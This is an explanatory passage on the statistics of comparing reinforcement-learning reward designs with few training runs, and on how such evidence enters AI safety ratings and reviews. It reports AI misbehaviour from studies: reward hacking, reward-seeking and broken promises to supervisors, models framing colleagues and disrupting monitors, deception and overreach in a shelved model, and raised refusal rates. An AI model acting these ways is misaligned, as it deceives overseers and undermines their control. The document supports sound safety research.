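A study with 17 training runs per arm is not feasible for the largest models. For the 32B model that Zheng and colleagues trained to write programs, it would take about 380,000 GPU hours. Developers of frontier models typically do the full training only once. Several methods extract more information from a few runs or replace full runs with ones that need less compute. Each relies on an assumption that limits what the researcher can claim.

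### The argument that rigorous comparisons cost too much

Cost can be a problem even with very small agents. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous benchmarking, which means ranking algorithms by their performance on standard tasks, is often too expensive to do at all. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, or some 37 million runs in total. They treated these results as the truth and checked how well smaller studies would recover it:

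1. They drew between 10 and 1,000 results at random for each combination of algorithm and task.
2. They put the results on a common scale and averaged them over the tasks, which gave each algorithm one overall score.
3. They computed bootstrap confidence intervals for the scores, wide enough that all of them should be correct at once in 95% of studies.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and counted how often the intervals missed the true scores.

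Jordan and colleagues weighted the tasks equally or "adversarially", which prevents an algorithm from coming first only because the weights favour it. With 100 seeds per combination, the average interval was 0.150 wide with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial ones, which is wide for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that nobody should rely on such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, which means 11,200 runs for the whole comparison. With adversarial weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm is better on every task. Many well-known papers used one to five seeds, and raising that to a reliable number would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

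These figures are too pessimistic for a comparison of two rewards on one outcome measure. The researchers corrected their intervals for 112 combinations, which makes them about 1.8 times as wide, so the same precision takes more than three times as many runs. They also used the bootstrap, which needs more runs than a t-test to be reliable. They acknowledge that the best algorithm is easier to identify when there are fewer candidates and the gaps between them are large.

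Sigaud's lecture slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, give a much lower number, 15 seeds, as sufficient in general. By the earlier formula, 15 runs per arm can detect a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, so this advice holds only for large effects. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, found that the number of runs needed varies even between similar tasks. Five runs of each algorithm were enough to separate SAC from PPO on the HalfCheetah robot, but 30 of each were too few on a hopping robot.

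Jordan and colleagues' argument is stronger against broad claims, such as the claim that a reward works better across many tasks and models. They recommend presenting small benchmark studies as demonstrations of what can happen, and adding experiments on narrower questions about how an algorithm works. They surveyed 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers from a 2022 conference and found that 91% compared performance, but only 35% included these narrower experiments.

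### Adding runs in stages

A researcher who doesn't know the size of the effect could train a few agents per arm, test the difference, and train more only if the result is unclear. This saves runs when the effect is large. But if she uses the ordinary 5% threshold every time, each additional test raises the overall risk of a false positive. The table shows approximately how much the risk rises for large samples, with equal numbers of runs added between tests.

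| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A sequential test prevents this by using stricter thresholds, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole study stays at 5%. With two tests, for example, each p-value has to be below about 2.9%. AdaStop is a sequential version of the permutation test for reinforcement learning. The following example shows how such a test works for two rewards:

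1. Before training, the researcher fixes the number of runs per stage, say five per arm, and the maximum, say 30 per arm. She divides the 5% among the six stages, which gives each about 0.83%.
2. She trains five agents with each reward and calculates the difference between the averages.
3. She applies an ordinary permutation test to the ten results. Its lowest possible p-value with five runs per arm is 0.79%, so she can stop at this stage only if every agent in one arm scores higher than every agent in the other.
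4. Otherwise, she trains five more agents per arm and tests all 20 together. To find the new threshold, she shuffles the labels within each stage many times and replays the study for each shuffle. She sets the threshold so that at most 0.83% of the replays cross a threshold for the first time at this stage.
5. She continues until the real difference crosses a threshold or she reaches 30 runs per arm. In the second case, the study is undecided.

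If the rewards have the same effect, the six chances of stopping wrongly add up to at most 5%. AdaStop can also compare more than two agents and controls the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons.

Testing halfway through as well as at the end moderately reduces the average number of runs when the effect is about as large as planned. For an effect size of 1, a study with a single test needs 17 runs per arm. With two equally strict tests, the maximum rises to about 19, but the average falls to between 14 and 15 because nearly half of the studies stop halfway. If there is no effect, almost all studies continue to the maximum, so the researcher trains slightly more agents than with a single test.

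Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect. In the same two-test design, studies that stop halfway overestimate the difference by about 40% on average, because they stop only when the observed difference is large. The decision is still valid, but anyone who needs the size of the effect should use a method that corrects for early stopping or train more agents.

AdaStop's guarantee for small samples covers only the claim that the two arms have different distributions of results. For averages, Mathieu and colleagues have a guarantee only for large samples, so unequal spread between the arms remains a problem, as in other permutation tests. In one caption, they also describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on the hopping robot because the test reached its maximum of 30 runs. That result is undecided, and the test could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

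Sigaud's slides summarise AdaStop as adding one seed at a time until the difference is confirmed. A reader who did this with an ordinary t-test would get the inflated error rates in the table. AdaStop prevents this by using stricter thresholds and a maximum number of seeds that the researcher sets beforehand.

### Pairing runs

Pairing, which can save many runs in cheap simulations, can also match training runs that share a seed or a starting checkpoint. If runs have a standard deviation of σ and the two results within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

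2σ² × (1 − ρ)

In large studies, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. The saving is slightly smaller with few runs because estimating the spread of the differences uses up some of the information. For an effect size of 1, which takes 17 runs per arm without pairing, the numbers are:

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

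With only three runs per arm, pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation is above about 0.6.

The researcher has to measure this correlation, and a few pairs are not enough to measure it well. A measured correlation of 0.5 from five pairs has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to almost 1. With 20 pairs, the interval is still 0.07 to 0.77. She should plan the study as if the arms were unpaired, unless earlier experiments with similar models show a high correlation.

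Sigaud suggests sharing only the environment's seed, which works for small simulations where the environment causes much of the variation. For language models, sharing the seed or the order of the data appears to help little. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights 60 times, using its ratings of its own answers as the reward. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended up very different. One model claimed human-like feelings, and another produced strings of hyphenated words.

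Pairing runs that share a starting checkpoint is more promising, but only in a study that uses several checkpoints. If the standard deviation is 5 points both between checkpoints and between runs from the same checkpoint, two runs from the same checkpoint have a correlation of 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5. If the study uses a single checkpoint, all runs already share it, so pairing does not further reduce the number of runs needed.

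### Branching from one checkpoint

Jordan and colleagues describe an experiment for a researcher who can do only one full run. She pauses training, changes one component, trains briefly, measures the result, and resets the agent to its earlier state before trying something else. To compare two rewards, she could train with reward A for 500 steps, save everything, including the training algorithm's internal state, and then train five 50-step branches with reward A and five with reward B from that saved state. If a full run takes 1,000 steps, this experiment takes the same number (500 + 10 × 50 = 1,000), while ten full runs would take 10,000.

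Branching shows how the two rewards change behaviour over the next 50 steps, starting from one particular agent. A claim about complete training holds only if the short-term difference also persists and switching rewards midway has the same effect as using the new reward from the start. More branches won't show how much the result depends on the first 500 steps, because all branches share them.

The branching point matters most for behaviours that the agent first discovers by chance. In the simple model of reward hacking described earlier, once the agent has found the cheat, the odds of cheating double every three steps under reward A and every six steps under reward B. Branches that start when the odds are 1 in 100 show a clear difference after only 12 steps, with cheating rates of about 14% and 4%. If the branches start before the first cheat, only about 11% of them contain any cheating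 within 12 steps, so most show no difference between the rewards despite the large difference in their long-term effects.

A researcher can reduce this risk by branching from several points. She should choose them in advance, because picking the most interesting ones after seeing the run would bias the comparison.

### Using small models to predict large ones

Small models can be trained many times, as Zhong's 60 runs show, but it is hard to predict from them what a large model would do. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a penalty on models with 1, 3 and 10 billion weights, with a standard error of 1 percentage point at each size. She fits a straight line to the effects against the logarithm of model size and extends it to 100 billion weights. The prediction has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 95% interval extends more than 4 points either side of it. This assumes that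 the relationship is a straight line, and three sizes are barely enough to test that.

Even the direction of a trend across model sizes can depend on the experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo 3 models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating, then measured misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests. When the models learned about the cheats from their instructions, the overall misalignment rate was 4.0% for the 7B model and 6.4% for the 32B model. When they learned about the cheats from additional training documents instead, the rates were 10.0% and 12.8% in two runs of the 7B model, but 5.7% and 6.3% in two runs of the 32B model. Extrapolating from these results to a larger model would therefore predict more misalignment in the first case and less in the second. The first trend may also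 be due to chance, since it comes from one run per size.

Small models are more useful for testing an explanation that makes predictions about scale. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts when training will favour reasoning about the reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the toy model, training can favour this reasoning even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial rarity against task diversity. Experiments with small language models could check whether the same line appears. If it does, researchers could base a prediction for a larger model on a tested relationship instead of a trend through a few points, though they would still have to check it on at least one larger model.

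### Studying one run closely

When only one run exists, researchers can compare the checkpoints saved during it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI did this to test whether OpenAI's o3 model was becoming more reward-seeking, meaning that it bases its behaviour on what it expects the grader to reward. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

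Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke, who worked on the study, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) of the agent that circled in a boat-racing game. It was reward hacking but had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model may avoid cheating because it expects the grader to notice. It then looks the same as a model that does what its developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

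The researchers separated the two possibilities by changing what the model had learned about the grader:

1. They wrote descriptions of two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model turned each set of preferences into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply imitate an example.
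3. The researchers took a checkpoint and fine-tuned one copy on each world's documents, about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with about 300 samples per copy in each test, and measured how often each style appeared.
5. The difference between the copies shows how strongly the model follows the grader when its preference conflicts with that of the users.

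Describing only the grader's preference failed in early experiments because models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU regulation, which OpenAI describes as a control that the model should find less important. To validate the method, they trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party each time.

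During the o3 run, the model increasingly followed the grader, on average across 14 programming tests. The average changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. This comparison is a useful control because a model that had only become more responsive to training documents should have changed in both cases.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a programming task by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer completing the task.

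| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew by 62 points, with a sampling margin of error of about 9 points. Each percentage also depends on how a particular fine-tune turned out, but the growth would be doubtful only if results from separate fine-tunes of the same checkpoint had a standard deviation of more than 15 points. The late checkpoint therefore almost certainly responds more strongly to these documents than the earlier one.

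The absolute rates of promise-breaking are harder to interpret than the differences. The late checkpoint broke the promise in nearly 87% of cases without any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed its behaviour. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that exposure to text about honesty was enough to make the models more honest.

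A single run is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur, but it provides very little evidence about how often the same training would produce it. If the researchers did not select the run for its result, seeing the behaviour in that run rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates below 5%. Testing more checkpoints from the run doesn't help with this, because they are all affected by the same chance events in training.

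The run also has no comparison arm, so reward-seeking may have grown because of the reward, the choice of tasks, or a more capable model's ability to apply what it has read. Branching from an early checkpoint and training with a different reward could help separate these causes. The results support the study's cautious conclusion that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they can't show that a particular reward design was responsible.

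Comparing checkpoints can also narrow down when in training a behaviour arises. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from every stage, and *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* uses them to find when the model begins to mention that it may be in a test. It did so in about 1% of cases during pretraining. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the rate substantially, training on pairs of better and worse answers brought it back down, and reinforcement learning raised it again. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the fall.

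### Measuring what training favours

A single run contains thousands of scored attempts, which can show why a behaviour is becoming more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its developers, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training methods. They want to measure what training favours instead of relying on qualitative arguments.

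In the simple model of reward hacking, the pressure towards a behaviour is the difference in average reward between attempts that show it and attempts that don't. Suppose that during one part of a run, the agent mentions the grader in 500 of 10,000 attempts. It passes the test in 60% of those attempts and in 50% of the others. The pressure towards mentioning the grader is then 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the researcher can detect it from one run.

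The calculation assumes that mentioning the grader caused the higher reward, but the agent may mention it more often on easy tasks, where reward is higher anyway. Comparing attempts at the same task removes this problem, and most current algorithms already generate several attempts per task. A behaviour can also spread without earning reward itself, because training strengthens another behaviour that tends to occur with it.

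These measurements can show that reward A favours cheating more than reward B does once cheating occurs, but not whether the agent in the next run will discover the cheat early, late or never.

### Replication by other teams

Other teams can supply the runs that one team can't afford. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method of the o3 study to checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking.

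The Olmo 3 result doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in their data, training tasks and amount of reinforcement learning. The same kind of training did make Olmo 3 mention tests more often, so it was strong enough to change some of the model's reasoning about its situation. If we treat the two models as a random sample of reinforcement learning runs, one positive result out of two is compatible with reward-seeking increasing in anywhere from about 1% to 99% of such runs.

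Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, attempted a larger replication. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had found that Anthropic's models became misaligned in other ways after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Anthropic had not published the models or tasks, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with four open models and the same three cheats. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, then did two reinforcement learning runs per model. The table shows the runs that learned to cheat.

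| Model | Run | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B | 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B | 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, did not learn to cheat in this version, but did when their instructions also described the cheats. In that case, GPT-OSS 120B was significantly less misaligned overall than the comparison models, while the other three models were more misaligned. The replication therefore supports the claim that cheating can lead to wider misalignment, but not that it reliably does.

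The measurements also differed from Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge, because the original one had counted confused or meaningless answers as misaligned. They also picked most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating had peaked. Either choice could change the misalignment rate even if the training were the same.

Anthropic reduced the wider misalignment with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with bad intentions. Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit. They trained the Olmo 7B model with six instructions, and it framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with instructions that permitted or requested cheating. But they did only one run per instruction, and in the table above, two runs of this model differed by 26 points in how often they framed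 a colleague. Misalignment rates were also low overall, which left little room for improvement. The experiment is too small to show that inoculation prompting fails on open models.

A replication can also succeed on one model but not on others. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning on scenarios about traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on many other tests. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS 20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their training data were not good enough to improve those models, and that the newer models had less room for improvement.

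### Why setups can differ more than seeds

A new seed changes the random choices within an experiment, but a new setup can change the probabilities of those choices. In the simple model of reward hacking, the agent starts by cheating in one out of 10,000 attempts, and half of all runs end with cheating rates above 90%. If another team's model starts at one in a million, fewer than 1% of runs will end that way. The two teams could each train ten agents, find that nearly all their results fit their expectations, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the reward leads to cheating.

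Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this dependence on the starting point. It argues for a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which tendencies from pretraining and early fine-tuning influence what a model later learns from rewards. The GPT-OSS models that never learned to cheat from documents may be an example. They had also gone through OpenAI's complete training beforehand, while the Olmo models started from an earlier stage.

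As with checkpoints, more runs within one setup can't reduce the error caused by variation between setups, but spreading the runs over several teams, each with its own setup, can. Suppose the true effect of a penalty has a standard deviation of 4 points across setups, and runs within a setup have a standard deviation of 3 points. One team with 20 runs per arm would estimate the average effect across setups with a standard error of 4.1 points. Five teams with four runs per arm each would reduce this to 2.0 points with the same total of 40 runs.

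Teams can combine results in this way only if they use the same outcome measure and publish failures as well as successes. It also helps if they publish the score of every run, as Golechha and colleagues did for the document-trained models that learned to cheat. Other researchers can then separate the variation between seeds from the variation between setups, even if each team did only two runs.

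## How the evidence enters a safety rating

Most people who rely on a comparison of rewards see only a safety rating, not the scores from the training runs. A safety rating is a published judgement of how dangerous a model is or how well a company manages the danger. A developer may rate its own models in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, or in a longer risk report. An outside organisation may review that rating or produce its own. Indexes such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade whole companies, and auditors check a company against a written standard.

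The best-known ratings of misalignment risk come from the AI company Anthropic. Its August 2026 risk report rates several kinds of catastrophic risk separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### From three runs to a rating

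In the invented example below, a research team compares two rewards with three runs each, and the result passes through the documents that lead to a rating.

| Document | Content | Sample size shown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | Cheating rates of 6%, 9% and 15% with the old reward, and 2%, 6% and 10% with the new one | 3 runs per arm |
| Internal summary | "The new reward cuts cheating from 10% to 6%" | None |
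| Training plan for the next release | New reward, new data and a new base model | 1 run |
| System card | "Improved training has brought cheating down to 2%" | 5,000 episodes |
| Risk report | "Our training makes severe misbehaviour unlikely", citing the system card | None |
| Outside review | "A rating of 'low' is reasonable" | None |

The logged runs do not establish that the new reward works, because the 95% interval for the difference, by Welch's test, runs from about 14 points in its favour to about 6 points against it. The internal summary gives the correct averages but leaves out the runs, so nobody relying on it can calculate that interval. The system card reports a sample of 5,000 episodes, but they all come from one model. They show that this model cheats on 2% of the tests, give or take 0.4 points, but provide almost no evidence about why.

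The rating of "low" may still be correct, because the developer tested the finished model directly. But the explanation is unsupported, which starts to matter when the developer trains another model with the same reward and cites the explanation as a reason to expect good behaviour.

### The released model and the next one

A released model is the product of one finished training run, so its safety rating is based on test episodes and requires no further training runs. The main doubts are whether the tests resemble real use and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

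A forecast for the next model is a different matter. Suppose a developer has trained five models with the same method, and their misbehaviour rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The confidence interval for the method's true average is

mean ± *t* × *s*/√*N*

where *s* is the standard deviation, *N* the number of runs, and *t* the threshold for *N* − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2.78. This gives 4 ± 2.5, so the average may be as high as about 6.5%.

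The next run will not land exactly on the average. Its expected distance from the average has variance *s*², and the estimate of the average has variance *s*²/*N*. Adding the two gives the prediction interval, the range in which the next single run should fall 95% of the time:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*N*)

For the five models this is 4 ± 6.1, so the next model may misbehave in about 10% of episodes. The table shows how both upper limits change with the number of runs if the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

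| Runs | Upper limit for the average | Upper limit for the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 8.0% |

More runs bring the limit for the average closer to 4%, but the limit for the next run never falls below about 7.9%. Lowering it further requires a more consistent training method. A single run gives no standard deviation, so the developer would have to use one from other experiments to calculate either interval. If she used 3 percentage points, a 4% rate in one model would be compatible with a rate of about 12% in the next.

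The calculation assumes that the rates follow a bell curve. That is doubtful here, because it gives a lower limit of −2% and a rate can't be negative. Rates near zero usually have a long upper tail, so the true upper limit may exceed 10%. A cruder forecast avoids the assumption. If six runs come from the same method, each is equally likely to be the worst, so after five runs the next model has a one in six chance of being worse than all of them. Lowering that chance to 5% requires 19 earlier runs.

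A developer's safety rating can include a forecast about future models. Anthropic published its first misalignment rating in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the assessment to apply to future models within a stated scope, which required similar capabilities and a similar risk profile. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met this condition but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

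This condition is sensible, but models with similar capabilities can still behave differently. Chang and colleagues found that models pretrained separately on the same data often had different weaknesses. A developer who extends a rating to a new model therefore has to test its behaviour as well as its abilities.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its two risk reports of 2026, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. The rating concerns particular finished models, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and one called Model 2, but part of the argument for it is about how Anthropic trains models in general. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed.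 Four other claims support this one, and each would need a different kind of sample.

| Basis of the supporting claim | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment | Sample that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Earlier models |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely | Models trained that way |
| The specific training of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely | Repeated runs of that training |
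| Alignment assessment | Unlikely | Episodes and other tests of the finished models |

Anthropic's outline of the argument gives no number of training runs for any of the four. The alignment assessment needs none. The obvious way to test the effect of the specific training would be to repeat it, but nobody is likely to do that with a model of this size, so developers look closely at the one run instead. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a chapter on monitoring the environments and data during training. Monitoring can reveal that an environment rewards cheating, but it can't show how often the same training would produce a misaligned model.

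Experience with earlier models is a small sample from a changing process. Even if ten earlier models were all free of severe misalignment and came from one unchanged method, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of 26%. In fact, each model had different data and training, and any misalignment the tests missed would make the record look better than it was. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A prediction interval based on smaller models would not account for such a change.

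METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the rating in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

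A safety rating based on a model's limited capabilities largely avoids the problem of too few runs. If the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating can hold despite considerable uncertainty about its motives, and researchers can test its capabilities directly. But this basis for the rating weakens as models improve. A more capable model would need stronger evidence of alignment, so claims about training methods, and the number of runs behind them, would become important.

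Outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence that convinced them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to a British parliamentary committee. The stated reason for the redactions is that the information could help other developers. The number of runs behind a result would rarely help them, so a developer could usually disclose it even where the training recipe has to stay secret.

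### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

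OpenAI had to decide whether to release this particular model, so its tests of this model were the relevant evidence. The announcement gave no number of training runs, and the decision didn't depend on one. It would have been the same even if nine other runs of the same training had produced honest models.

A claim about the training would be much weaker, because a single deceptive model can't show how often the method produces deceptive models. Engineers who want to fix the problem need to know that frequency.

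Training new models until one passes makes the rating less reliable. Suppose a model that is too deceptive to release has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. A developer who trains up to five such models and releases the first to pass has a 41% chance of releasing one. The published test results would look the same as those of a developer whose first model passed. A rater therefore needs to know how many candidates the developer tested, and whether the final one also passed tests that were not used to choose it.

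### Comparing successive models

Developers and journalists often compare a new model with its predecessor. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and links this to new training techniques. With enough test episodes, such comparisons are good evidence that one model behaves better than the other, but poor evidence of what caused the difference.

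Suppose one model cheats on 12% of tasks and its successor on 5%, and the developer changed both the reward and the base model. The 7-point fall could combine a 6-point drop from the new base model, a 3-point drop from luck in training and a 2-point rise from the new reward. The two test results are therefore not enough to tell whether the new reward reduced cheating or increased it.

Even if the reward were the only change, a 7-point fall could be due to chance. When the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, two runs of the same method differ by more than 8.3 points 5% of the time. To attribute the fall to the reward, the developer needs to compare groups of runs that differ only in the reward, with more than one run in each group.

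### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, but only on the usual data. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour that were separate from the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3.

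The baseline had neither the new conversations nor the new reward, so either could explain the gain. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Because both models were trained on the same conversations, the reward is the more likely cause of the gain.

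The study describes one trained model per arm, and its main text doesn't say how many times training was repeated. The error bars in its charts cover only the choice of test samples. All 53 tests compare the same two models, so treating them as independent evidence about the reward would be pseudoreplication. If they were independent, a split of 44 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in a million. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment tests tend to rise and fall together across models, though only weakly on average.

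The study doesn't measure how much results vary between runs, which determines how much of a gain chance could explain. With one run per arm, a gain of 9.1 points is outside the usual range of chance only if the between-run standard deviation is below about 3.3 points. An average over many tests may well vary less than that, but scores for single behaviours can vary more. A version trained only on health conversations raised the score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks from 13.6% to 40.0%. Chance could explain that rise if the standard deviation were more than 9.5 points, and reward hacking can vary that much when some runs discover a cheat and others don't.

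The additional arms provide some replication. On a set of alignment questions, for example, both the main trait-trained model and the health-only version beat the baseline, and the model trained for general helpfulness did not. If we count these as two runs with a trait reward and two without, there are six ways to choose which two of the four had the trait reward, so even perfect separation has a one-sided p-value of 1/6. The consistent direction of the results and the helpfulness arm make a real effect plausible. Samyani and Jozdien found support for it in one open model and much weaker effects in others.

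A rater could also misjudge the kind of improvement. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday requests, it refused 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained the gains by keeping only cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. This check strengthens the result for these two models, but it adds no training runs.

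### What laws and frameworks require

The main American rules for these ratings do not appear to set a number of training runs. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties for large developers are to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

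The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could include rules on evidence, though such standards more often cover who checks what than how many models a developer trains.

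These rules leave most decisions about evidence to the developer's framework or the auditor's judgement. If a framework promises only to "evaluate training methods for their effect on deception", a developer with one run per arm has kept the promise, and an auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong. An auditor who also judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion would have to ask how many runs there were. Reviewers can make that judgement even if the law sets no minimum for evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February 2026 rating of "very low" for a different risk, from automated research.

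### Grading the evidence as medicine does

Panels that write medical treatment guidelines often use a system called GRADE to show how strong the evidence is in summaries that leave out the details of the studies. GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for design flaws, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished.

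Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues set out the rules for imprecision in *GRADE guidelines 6* (2011). Reviewers first check whether the confidence interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions, such as a useful benefit and no benefit. If it does, they lower the certainty rating. Otherwise, they compare the total number of patients with the "optimal information size", the number that a single adequately powered trial would need. They usually lower the rating if the total is smaller, because large effects in small early trials often shrink in later ones.

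The same steps work for OpenAI's trait study, with training runs in place of patients. Seeds assign chance events at random, so a controlled comparison of rewards can start with a rating of high. Suppose the rater considers an average gain of 5 points worthwhile.

1. With an assumed between-run standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for the 9.1-point gain runs from about 1 to 17 points. With 5 points, it runs from about −5 to 23. Both ranges include gains too small to matter.
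2. Detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% power would take 7 runs per arm if the standard deviation is 3 points. The study has one in each of its main arms.
3. The sample falls so far short that a rater could reasonably lower the certainty by two levels, from high to low.
4. The weaker results with other models are a reason to go down another level, to very low, if the claim is about language models in general.

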